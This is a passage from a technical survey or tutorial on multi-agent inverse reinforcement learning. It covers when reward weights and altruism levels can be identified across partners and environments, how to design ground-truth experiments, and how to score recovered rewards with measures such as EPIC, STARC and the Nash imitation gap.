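Some ambiguities remain no matter how the environment changes. The earlier result about rain and other things that change independently of the agent still holds when the weather differs between environments, even if the weather affects how the agent moves.

Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which wind pushes the agent. Observing up to four experts, each under a different wind pattern, narrowed the set of possible rewards, but adding a fifth did not narrow it further. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind pattern, so those four experts were enough for prediction.

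A rank calculation can also show in advance whether another environment is worth visiting. For an unrestricted reward, a third environment adds |S| unknown values to the system and raises its rank by at least |S|. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, every reward that fits the first two environments already predicts the right behaviour in the third, so watching the agent there would only reduce estimation error.

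For linear rewards, the problem arises only if some weighted sum of the features depends solely on the part of the state that the agent can't control. An analyst who finds such a feature can drop it and report its weight as unknown. Alternatively, the analyst can give the agent some control over its exposure to rain, for example by offering a sheltered route, so that its dislike of rain can affect its choice.

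### Changing the partner and changing the dynamics

Observing an agent with new partners resolves different ambiguities about its reward than observing it under new dynamics. Liu and Lin (2026) show this in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* for a softmax-like agent whose reward may depend on its partners' actions.

Changing the dynamics can't make up for observing too few partners. Suppose that, for each partner observed so far, a reward for the partner's actions has the same average in every state. The reward then adds the same amount at every step whatever agent 1 does, so changing the building's layout would not reveal it. Observing agent 1 with a partner for whom the average varies between states could reveal it.

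New partners can't always compensate for fixed dynamics either. If the reward can be any function of the state and joint action, it can include a shaping term that uses the transition probabilities for each joint action. Averaging this term over any partner's behaviour gives a shaping term for the transitions that agent 1 faces with that partner. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal the term, whichever partner is used, unless the transition rule changes.

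Liu and Lin also calculate how many partner policies identification takes. They let the reward depend on the partners' actions through K known features, with separate coefficients for every state and own action. With M states, the analyst needs at least

(MK − 1) / (M − 1)

different partner policies, rounded up. Suppose there are 50 states and five partners, each of whom either helps or doesn't. If the reward can depend on exactly who helps, K is 32 and the analyst needs 33 policies. If it depends only on how many help, K is 6 and 7 policies are enough. If it rises by the same amount with each helper, K is 2 and 3 policies are enough. When the features restrict the reward in this way, one transition rule is usually sufficient, although the analyst may need additional partner policies.

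Requiring the weights to stay the same across states and actions is a stronger restriction, so two partners were enough in the rubble example. For a particular feature list, the rank of the stacked matrix determines whether a given set of partners is enough.

### Partners who are too alike

Small differences between partners can satisfy a rank condition without providing useful data. If the second partner in the rubble example helped 54% of the time instead of 90%, the rank would still be 4. But with 100 turns per partner, the standard error of w1 would be about 8, and the analyst would need nearly 80 times as many turns to match the precision with the 90% partner.

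Liu and Lin prove that this weakness doesn't depend on the rest of the design. When partners choose independently, the influence of one partner's action on the data is proportional to how much the observed partner policies differ, and the influence of a combination of two partners' actions is proportional to the square of that difference. Policies that are ten times closer together therefore require about 100 times as much data for an effect of one partner and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that requires two. Adding environments or partners from the same narrow range doesn't change these rates.

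In simulations of firms choosing whether to enter markets, reducing the spread of the rival's policies by a factor of 20 made the confidence interval about 30 times wider for a payoff that depended on the rival, but hardly changed it for one that didn't.

Their airline data have the same problem. Southwest was active in 95% of the 2,204 observations of American and Southwest on 241 routes. Some effects of Southwest on American's payoff were identified according to the rank calculation, but the narrowest confidence interval among them was 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units.

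An analyst can detect this before fitting any weights. Liu and Lin divided the routes into groups and measured how much Southwest's behaviour varied between them. They then simulated data in which Southwest followed one policy everywhere, with the same number of observations per group. For three of the five ways they defined groups and states, the real variation was no larger than sampling noise could produce.

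### Separating altruism from self-interest

Regrouping agents can also show whether an agent cares about its partner or has the same interest itself. In the earlier example, an explorer who liked only searching but cared about a medic who liked only evacuations acted on the weights (1, 3), as did a selfish explorer whose own weights were (1, 3). If each explorer is instead paired with a scout whose own weights are (2, 0), the caring explorer adds the scout's weights to its own and acts on (3, 0), while the selfish one still acts on (1, 3).

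Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea for groups of n agents. Agent i acts on the reward

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i / (n − 1) × Σ r_k(s, a_k),

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. The *intrinsic reward* r_i is what the agent wants for itself, and the *altruism level* λ_i is how much it cares about the others' average intrinsic reward. A level of 0 means that the agent is selfish, and a negative level means that it wants the others to do badly. If every level is −1, the game is zero-sum. If every level is n − 1, all the agents share one reward.

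The model makes three substantial assumptions: agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, each agent's altruism is the same towards all the others, and each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action. Villin and Dimitrakakis don't regard the last assumption as restrictive, because the state can record joint outcomes such as "the rubble has been lifted". Recording these outcomes makes the state space larger.

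They prove that a single group identifies each intrinsic reward only up to potential shaping, even when the altruism levels are known. In a second group, an agent faces different averaged transitions, and the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues applies with groups in place of environments. If β is known and the rank is 2|S| − 1 for every agent's pair of groups, the behaviour determines all the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

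Meeting the condition needn't take many people, because one extra agent makes it possible to observe everyone in two groups. With agents 1 to n + 1, the groups could be

- everyone except agent n + 1;
- everyone except agent 1;
- everyone except agent 2.

For pairs, this means three people and all three possible pairings.

The theorem also appears to require that each agent have at least one partner whose intrinsic reward isn't constant. If all of an agent's partners have constant intrinsic rewards, they gain equally from every outcome, so caring about them can't affect the agent's behaviour. Its altruism level then couldn't be identified in any grouping.

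### Two ways to estimate altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate rewards and altruism with two Bayesian methods, which combine a prior distribution over the unknowns with the demonstrations. The *direct* method computes the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards, then calculates the probability of the demonstrations under that equilibrium. Like other fits that solve a game at every step, it requires heavy computation, and the game may have several equilibria.

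The *policy-first* method finds policies that could have produced each group's trajectories, then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. One version measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The other, the *policy stability gap*, measures how far each agent's policy is from a softmax response to its partners' policies. The stability gap takes less computation because it only has to evaluate the existing policies, not search for better ones. It doesn't require exact equilibrium play, but it still measures mistakes against softmax behaviour.

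The tests used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions, with players drawn from a pool of four agents. Every method received 200 trajectories in total, either all from one group or split evenly among the four possible groups, so any gain from regrouping came from variation in the groups, not from extra data. The table gives the error in the altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

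| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

With the best method, regrouping cut the altruism error by a factor of about 15 and the intrinsic reward error by a factor of about 7. MAMQL and MA-AIRL, adapted to the altruism model but given only one group, had altruism errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

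Surprisingly, the direct method did well even with one group. Without limits on the intrinsic rewards, almost any altruism levels could explain one group's behaviour, so something other than the data must have narrowed them down. The prior probably helped, since it favours rewards near zero and the true rewards were all 0 or 1. The demonstrators also played exactly the kind of equilibrium the direct method assumes. An analyst studying people couldn't count on either advantage.

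The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where its errors grew with the number of trajectories. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets. The six agents in those games could form 15 groups of four, and using as few as five groups substantially reduced the ambiguity. If the total number of trajectories is fixed, each additional group leaves fewer for the others.

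Their second test used a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states and three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One chef valued delivering meals, one valued cooking, and one valued both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The researchers used each method to learn from 1,000 trajectories and then build a replacement for one chef at altruism levels from −8 to 8, a far wider range than in the demonstrations. They compared this replacement with one that used the true rewards.

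| Error in | Stability gap, three pairs | Stability gap, one pair | MAMQL, one pair | Copying the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism level | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 | – |
| Intrinsic rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 | – |
| Replacement's policy | 0.082 | 0.340 | 0.254 | 0.188 |
| Remaining chef's results | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.450 | 0.548 |

As the researchers raised the altruism level of the MAMQL replacement, the remaining chef's results did not improve and sometimes got worse. Because the motives were poorly separated, the replacement was trying to help the chef obtain things the chef did not want. The researchers did not run the direct method here because it would have taken too much computation, so its good results from one group remain untested in a more structured task.

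### Choosing the most informative setting

An experimenter who can design the setting can learn much faster than one who relies on whatever variation happens to occur. Amin and Singh consider the extreme case, in which the experimenter can set every transition probability and the agent makes no mistakes. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the remaining state's reward is 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

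A single environment can include such a choice for every state, and each answer halves the remaining range. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 20 environments.

Real experimenters have fewer options, such as moving the walls of a maze. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to guarantee the largest possible reduction in the set of rewards that still fit the demonstrations. They tested this rule on a 10 × 10 grid with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. After 25 mazes, the error in the worst-estimated cell was 0.27 with their rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Their rule matched that method's final result after 16 mazes.

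The same approach works for choosing partners. The analyst lists weight vectors that fit the existing data, then looks for a partner for whom those vectors predict very different behaviour from the agent. In the rubble example, the partner who never helps is a better choice than the one who helps 90% of the time, because the three predictions range from 0.27 to 0.73 with the former and only from 0.73 to 0.93 with the latter. If no natural partner behaves that way, the experimenter could use a scripted one, as long as the agent knows what to expect from it.

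### Exclusion restrictions

When experiments aren't possible, variation in the existing data may serve the same purpose. Economists who study competing firms rely on *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some variable affects one firm's profit but not its rivals'. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) lists this among the standard conditions for identifying payoffs in dynamic games.

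For a rescue team, the variable might be the medic's fatigue. A tired medic helps less often, so an explorer who can see the fatigue effectively works with several different partners. Fatigue must not enter the explorer's own reward. An explorer who does more out of concern for an exhausted medic would violate this restriction, and the analyst would misread that concern as a response to the medic's lower chance of helping.

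The other standard conditions are also demanding. The analyst must know the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on the agents, and all the data must come from one equilibrium. The agents must not respond to any shared circumstance that the analyst can't see. In two studies that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, ignoring lasting differences between markets made competition seem to matter much less than it did.

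These studies also usually set the payoff of one action to zero. In a model of firms entering and leaving a market, for instance, the data can't separate the cost of entering, the cost of operating and the money recovered on leaving, so researchers often assume one of the three is zero. For a single firm, this assumption doesn't distort the predicted effect of a known subsidy. But if the transitions or the discount factor change, it can give a predicted effect the wrong sign.

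In a game, even the subsidy prediction is unreliable. If a bonus changes how the explorer behaves, it also changes the medic's transitions, so the medic's predicted response can depend on which action's reward the analyst set to zero.

### Symmetry, sparsity and imperfect demonstrators

*Symmetry* can mean that an agent cares how many partners help but not which ones. This assumption reduced the number of partner policies from 33 to 7 in the example with five partners. It is reasonable when partners are interchangeable colleagues, but doubtful when their roles differ, as with a medic and an explorer.

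Symmetry can also help determine γ, which the rank checks take as known. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that each firm's discount factor can be identified if its rivals are interchangeable in its payoff and their past actions do not directly affect that payoff.

The discount factor γ deserves checking, because most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. For one group of Iowa farmers, Hao and colleagues assumed only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, and found a discount factor between 0.68 and 0.85.

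*Sparsity* is the assumption that most weights are zero. In the rubble example with only the first partner, it rules out (4, −1) but leaves (2, 0) and (0, 1), each with one nonzero weight. A common rule then picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights, here (0, 1). But this choice depends on the units. If the analyst counted the three people freed by each successful lift instead of the lift itself, (2, 0) would become (0.67, 0), and the rule would pick it instead.

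The mazes are a more direct test because 94 of the 100 cells had a reward of zero. Amin and Singh tried a range of settings for a rule that favours sparse rewards on 100 single mazes. Even the best combination of settings left an average error above 5 in the worst-estimated cell, when the largest reward was 10.

Using several *imperfect demonstrators* who have the same weights and differ only in noise doesn't help if each acts alone in the same environment, because the same shaping terms don't affect any softmax agent's behaviour, whatever its β. In a team, differences in noise can help because they change what the partners face, as they did for the two stag hunters.

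Knowing how badly someone performs also helps narrow down the weights. In the earlier example, an error-free rescuer took the central route, which showed that an evacuation is worth between two and four searches. Suppose a second rescuer with the same weights takes the north route, and the analyst knows that the rescuer loses at most the value of one search by doing so. An evacuation can then be worth at most three searches. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit on the loss, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

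### Checks before collecting data

An analyst can do most of this work before collecting the demonstrations, using rough guesses of the partners' policies or estimates from a small pilot study.

1. Build the stacked matrix for the planned partners and environments, and check that its rank is the number of weights plus |S| for each setting. If it falls short, find the combinations of weights that leave behaviour unchanged.
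2. Match the remedy to the ambiguity. If two partner-averaged features are proportional, look for a different partner. If a feature amounts to potential shaping, change the dynamics or the effective discount factor, or add a deadline. If the agent can't influence a feature, give it some control or drop the feature.
3. List several weight vectors that would be hard to tell apart, simulate the agent's behaviour under each, and choose the settings where the predictions differ most.
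4. Use the same simulations to estimate the standard error of each weight for the planned number of trajectories. If an error is too large, try more distinct partners before asking for more data.
5. Run a pilot. Check that the partners' policies differ by more than sampling noise, that the agent knows which partner it has, and that each group settles on one way of playing.
6. Write down every assumption that the data can't test, such as a payoff set to zero or partners treated as interchangeable, and plan to refit the weights without it.

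## Designing and scoring a test against known weights

A rank check establishes only whether ideal data would determine the weights. To test whether a particular program finds them from a realistic number of trajectories, researchers usually run a *ground-truth experiment*, in which they build a simulated team, choose its weights, and see whether the program can recover them.

1. Fix the task: states, actions, transition rule, features, discount factor and behaviour model.
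2. Choose the true weights of each agent.
3. Compute the policies those weights produce, and simulate joint trajectories from them.
4. Give the fitting method the trajectories and anything else it may know, but not the weights.
5. Fit the weights and score them against the true ones.

If the game has several equilibria, step 3 also involves choosing one, and the experimenter should record which. Mixing equilibria makes the test harder for any method that assumes a single joint policy. Zhang and colleagues mixed them in one of their games, where half the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive.

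### Choosing the true weights

A single hand-set vector is easy to interpret, but it may suit the method by chance. In the evacuation turn, a fit that started from weights of 3 and 1 barely moved, so it would appear very accurate if the true weights were 3 and 1. Testing many random vectors is fairer. Drawing each weight from a normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length makes every direction equally likely. The worst results deserve as much attention as the average because they show which preferences the method tends to miss.

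The range from which the weights are drawn affects the scores. *Cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random vectors of three weights have an average similarity of 0 if the weights can be negative and 0.75 if they can't. A method that learned nothing and gave all three features equal weight would score 0.94 against the rescue explorer's true weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

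Cosine similarity also depends on the units of the features. Suppose an agent's true weights are 1 for an evacuation and 0.02 for each metre closer to a teammate, and the method learns 1 and 0.04. The cosine similarity is 0.9998, although the second weight is twice what it should be. If the agents can be up to 50 metres apart, measuring distance in units of 50 metres changes the weight vectors to (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the similarity drops to 0.95. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over a fixed set of trajectories before comparing weights.

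### Data, seeds and what the method knows

The test should use a range of trajectory counts that includes what a real study could collect and extends well beyond it, preferably in steps of four, for reasons explained below. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied the data from 100 to 10,000 decisions per agent. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a full set of demonstrations with half and a quarter of it.

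Results vary with the true weights, the simulated trajectories, and the starting point of the fit. An experimenter who varies only the starting point will underestimate the variation. Zhang and colleagues report three training seeds per method with one true reward per game, so their error bars don't show how each method would do with other rewards.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. With ten runs, the number Tran and colleagues used, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

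The experimenter must also decide what to tell the method:

- **The transition rule.** A method that knows it avoids one source of error that a real analyst may face. MA-UITD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works from the recorded transitions alone.
- **The inverse temperature β.** A method that knows β can recover the scale of the weights, so the scores should include scale. Otherwise only the direction of the vector is worth scoring.
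- **The partners' rewards or policies.** Exact partner policies remove the estimation error from the partner-averaged features. In a real team, the analyst usually has to estimate them.

It helps to give the method all the information first and then withhold one item at a time. The increase in error at each step is the effect of withholding that item.

### Baselines

Every score needs a comparison. Uniform and random weights show what a method would score without using the data. Refitting from several starting points shows how much the answer depends on where the fit starts. For scores based on behaviour, a policy that copies the demonstrated action frequencies is a useful baseline because it needs no reward.

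The experimenter should also run the true weights through the whole scoring procedure. If scoring requires training a new policy, the training may fail even with the correct reward, and the experimenter needs to know how often that happens.

### Finding the source of an error

When the fitting model matches the process that generated the data, an error in the estimated weights can come from the optimiser, a lack of identifiability, or too little data. The rubble example can separate these three causes. Here agent 1's true weights are 2 for joint success and 0 for its own helping, β is 1, and its first and second partners help 50% and 90% of the time.

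The experimenter should first fit the exact policy rather than simulated trajectories, to remove sampling error. With both partners the rank is full, so any remaining error must come from the optimiser. Suppose the program starts at (0, 0), takes steps of size 1, gives both partners equal weight, and stops when the predicted feature counts are within 0.01 of the true ones. It stops after 12 updates at about (0.71, 0.85). The weight on joint success takes more than 1,000 further updates to come within 0.01 of its true value, 2, because the likelihood is nearly flat in one direction.

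A simple way to catch this in a ground-truth experiment is to compare the likelihood of the true weights with that of the learned ones. Here the true weights fit better by about 0.005 per turn in average log-likelihood, so the optimiser had not found the maximum.

With only the first partner, the rank is deficient. Starting from (0, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 0), the fit reaches (0.4, 0.8), (1.6, 0.2) and (3.6, −0.8). All three have exactly the same likelihood as the true weights, and they differ from each other by multiples of (2, −1), the direction the data can't determine. If restarts reach different weights with *different* likelihoods, the optimiser is getting stuck.

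Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because even a tiny penalty on the squared weights would make every restart converge to (0.4, 0.8). The experimenter should switch off such penalties before running this check.

When the data are finite and the rank is full, the error should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. Quadrupling the data then halves the error, so it is convenient to increase the dataset fourfold at each step. In the rubble example, the standard error of the weight on joint success is about 0.91 with 100 turns per partner, 0.46 with 400, 0.23 with 1,600 and 0.11 with 6,400. If a penalty also lowered the estimate of that weight by 0.3 regardless of the amount of data, the typical total error would be 0.96, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.32. The drop from 0.96 to 0.55 is close to the expected halving, so the levelling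 off is clear only with the larger datasets.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| True weights fit better than learned weights | The optimiser stopped early or got stuck |
| Both fit equally well, and restarts disagree | The data can't determine the weights |
| Learned weights fit slightly better, and the error halves with four times the data | Sampling error |
| Learned weights fit much better | The simulation and the fitting model differ |

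The size of "slightly" follows from a standard result in statistics. For two identifiable weights and a large sample, the total log-likelihood of the learned weights exceeds that of the true ones by 1 on average, and by more than 3 in only 5% of datasets. The last row usually indicates a programming mistake, such as simulating with one β and fitting with another, unless the experimenter made the two models differ on purpose.

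Even when there is enough data, it may be the wrong data. Tran and colleagues tested this on their method, which pools many agents acting separately in the same environment with different rewards and assumes that each agent's policy combines a few shared patterns. In selected states, they deleted observations from the agents who revealed most about one pattern. In comparison states, they deleted the same number at random. The targeted deletions did more harm than the random ones. The error along the targeted pattern grew with the number of deletions, and the additional error was concentrated there.

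### Scores for weights and rewards

The most direct score compares the weights themselves. Since scale is usually unknown, the experimenter divides each vector by its length and measures the length of the difference. This error, e, carries the same information as the cosine similarity, because

e² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity).

Both scores ignore scale and depend heavily on the largest weights. They also count errors in weights that have no effect on behaviour, such as the weight on a shaping feature. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such errors matter to someone studying the agent's motives but not to someone who only wants to imitate it.

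Weights can be compared only if the true and learned rewards use the same features. MA-UITD learns its features with a neural network and gives each agent its own weight vector over them, so its weights have no true counterparts. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the rewards themselves, using two correlations. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the relationship between the learned and true rewards is to a straight line. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only how well the two rewards agree on the order of outcomes. Changing a reward's scale or adding a constant affects neither correlation, but potential shaping can change both.

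Pearson correlation and rank correlation can disagree. In Simple Spread, a game in which two agents try to cover two landmarks, MA-UITD's rewards had Pearson and rank correlations of 0.94 with the true rewards on 500 held-out episodes when actions were discrete. With continuous actions, the Pearson correlation was 0.83 and the rank correlation was 0.39. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many transitions have similar rewards when actions are continuous, so small errors reverse their order. The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. On a block-pushing task, Chen and colleagues' method had a higher rank correlation than a rival (0.81 against 0.79) but a lower Pearson correlation (0.72 against 0.83).

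### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale produce the same optimal policies, so several researchers have designed distances that treat them as equal. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

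where the experimenter draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the terms inside the average by exactly the opposite amount, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other, even under a different transition rule. The guarantee requires the chosen transitions to cover those the two optimal policies would produce.

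EPIC doesn't need the transition rule, but it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as jumping across the building in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on these transitions because the training data doesn't include them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that use the real transition rule. One version replaces R(s, a, s′) with

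E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to, and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that picks actions at random. The result is how much better action a is than what that policy does on average. This step removes shaping and also any differences that disappear when the reward is averaged over next states. Dividing by the length of the resulting vector removes scale, and the distance is the length of the difference.

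A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward loses at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward, while a large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a large share. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such upper bound on the loss. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual losses was 0.86 for the STARC distance above and 0.78 for EPIC.

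Some papers halve the STARC distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. With the Euclidean norm, orthogonal rewards are then about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead says that a distance of 0.5 means the rewards are roughly orthogonal.

Distances between rewards can be greatly overestimated when they are computed from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the unhalved distance, which has a maximum of 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The estimate was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the two rewards were still ranked correctly. An experimenter who includes a shaped copy of the true reward among the test cases will know what estimate to expect from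 a perfect recovery.

Both distances were designed for one agent, and Skalse and colleagues name the multi-agent case as a direction for future work. In practice, an experimenter can adapt them by comparing partner-averaged rewards one agent at a time, using the averaged transition rule. The distance then applies only to the partners used for averaging, so the experimenter has to recompute it for new partners.

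### Scores for behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks some common scores from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the learned reward leads to an action that is best under the true reward. A stronger score compares softmax policies, and the strongest compares the full rewards or action values.

**Feature-count difference** measures how far the predicted counts are from the demonstrated ones. A value near zero mostly confirms that the fit converged, and very different policies can have the same counts.

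**Policy divergence** compares action probabilities state by state. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π̂) over actions drawn from the true policy π, where π̂ is the learned policy. It is zero when the policies match. An average over demonstrated states doesn't measure divergence in other states, so a second average over the states the learned policy visits is also useful.

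**The Nash imitation gap** is the most any agent could gain, under the *true* rewards, by changing its policy while the others keep their learned ones. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) introduced it for games with very many similar agents. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses it for ordinary Markov games because a team can perform well when everyone follows the learned policies, even if one member would gain a lot by switching to another policy.

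A gap of zero means the learned policies are an equilibrium, but possibly a poor one. In the evacuation turn, two agents who always search have a gap of zero and earn 1 each, while the softmax demonstrators have a gap of 0.28 and earn 2.14 each. The gap should therefore be reported with the team's actual return and the demonstrators' own gap.

**Return after retraining** tests whether the learned reward still works in a new building or with a new partner. The experimenter trains new policies on the learned reward in the changed setting and measures how much true reward they collect. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the shortfall from the best possible return for both an error-free policy and a softmax policy. The softmax policy's shortfall also depends on the scale of the learned reward.

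Retraining in the original setting can miss serious errors. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that is highest for A, then C, then B. The agent chooses A under either ranking, but if A becomes unreachable, the learned reward leads it to C, the user's least favourite option. Retraining can also fail for reasons unrelated to the learned reward, for instance if the training program is unreliable or the team settles on a different equilibrium. Training several teams on the true reward shows how large those effects are.

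Many papers report a return without retraining a policy. Zhang and colleagues score the policy that each method learned alongside its reward, and this policy can be good even when the reward is not. In Simple Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary gets in its way. MAMQL's policy for the first agent had a return of −7.44, close to the demonstrator's −7.23, but its learned reward had a correlation of about zero with the true one. MA-AIRL's policy did worse, at −7.89, although its reward had a correlation of 0.58.

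**Posterior coverage** applies to Bayesian methods, which return a range of plausible weights. If the experimenter repeats the test with many true vectors drawn from the prior, a 90% interval should contain the true weight about 90% of the time. With 200 repetitions, observed coverage between about 86% and 94% is consistent with that. A method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, so the width of the intervals also matters. Coverage has the advantage of giving a method credit for correctly returning a wide interval when the data can't determine a weight.

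### One learned vector, conflicting scores

In the evacuation turn with β = 1, true weights of 3 for an evacuation and 1 for a search produce the same behaviour as weights of 1.76 and 0. The table scores a hypothetical method that learns the second pair for both agents, alongside the uniform baseline of 1 and 1. The correlations are for the explorer's reward, with each joint action weighted by how often it occurs in the demonstrations. In the last two rows, the explorer has a new partner who evacuates in 20% of rounds.

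| Score | True weights (3, 1) | Learned (1.76, 0) | Uniform (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Error in completed evacuations per round | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Policy divergence (KL) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Nash imitation gap | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| STARC distance (halved), original partner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
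| STARC distance (halved), new partner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Return after retraining, new partner | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The learned weights do very well with the original partner but poorly with a new one. They give no value to searching, so the retrained explorer keeps trying to evacuate with a partner who rarely joins in, and earns 0.6 per round when it could earn 1. The uniform weights fail to predict the original team but happen to produce the right choice with the new partner. They also have the lowest Nash gap, because they make each agent evacuate about a third of the time, which is close to one of the game's true equilibria.

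No single row is enough to show that a method recovered the weights. A reader who sees only a cosine similarity of 0.95 should ask for the uniform baseline's score, which is 0.89 here, and for at least one result with a new partner or environment.

### Errors outside the visited states

A correlation counts each situation as often as it appears in the test data, and held-out demonstrations come from the same team as the training ones. Suppose a rescue team never enters rooms where the floor is unstable, and the features include "standing on an unstable floor". That feature is zero at every step of every test trajectory, so learned weights of −10 and +10 give the same correlation, even though an agent trained with the +10 weight would head for those rooms.

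Gleave and colleagues observed a similar failure with AIRL, the single-agent method that MA-AIRL extends. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. AIRL learned two versions of the reward, and the policies it trained alongside them did about as well, at −5.43 and −5.05. But policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. They suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the original policies took and wrong on the paths that a new policy tried while learning.

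Tran and colleagues report two correlations for each agent, one over the states where the data include that agent and one over the states where the data include only other agents. With 128 agents and 500 decisions each, their pooled method had correlations of 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 in three simulated tasks on the states an agent had not visited. A comparable method that fits each agent separately had correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 on the same states.

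The difference affected behaviour in the third task, a simulated recommendation service, when Tran and colleagues made each agent's favourite genre scarcer. The returns of two methods that fit agents separately fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of time that agents spent in states they had not visited before. The pooled method showed no detectable loss. The researchers ran this test only where they could compute the best policy exactly, so that they would not mistake planning errors for reward errors.

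The second correlation still covers only states that some agent visited. In a small simulation, the experimenter can list and score every state and joint action. In a larger one, the result can depend on which states are tested. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading reward. It was identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's trajectories and 0.017 on random ones, but 0.397 on trajectories that mixed expert and random behavior, because these often went around the wall and then wandered. Policies trained on this reward scored −30.4.

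High-reward outcomes need particular attention because retraining pushes the policy toward them. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained to score well on a reward model, a program that rates responses. It reconstructs the reward by comparing a language model's responses before and after this training, and tests the method on five known reward models. The overlap between the top 10% of responses under the learned reward and the top 10% under the true reward was 89% to 93%, against about 10% for a random ranking. Rank correlations over all responses were 0.81 to 0.89. The equivalent check for a team would take joint trajectories from many different policies and compare the top 10% under each reward.

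## A search-and-rescue experiment worked through

The medic and explorer from the first section come from a ground-truth experiment that Wu and colleagues ran in 2023 to test a method called MIRL-ToM. The experiment is small enough to check by hand, and the paper prints the true weights, the learned weights and several behaviour scores. MIRL-ToM is no longer an obvious benchmark, however. Villin and Dimitrakakis, for instance, chose MAMQL and MA-AIRL as their state-of-the-art comparisons.

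### Agents who are unsure of their partner

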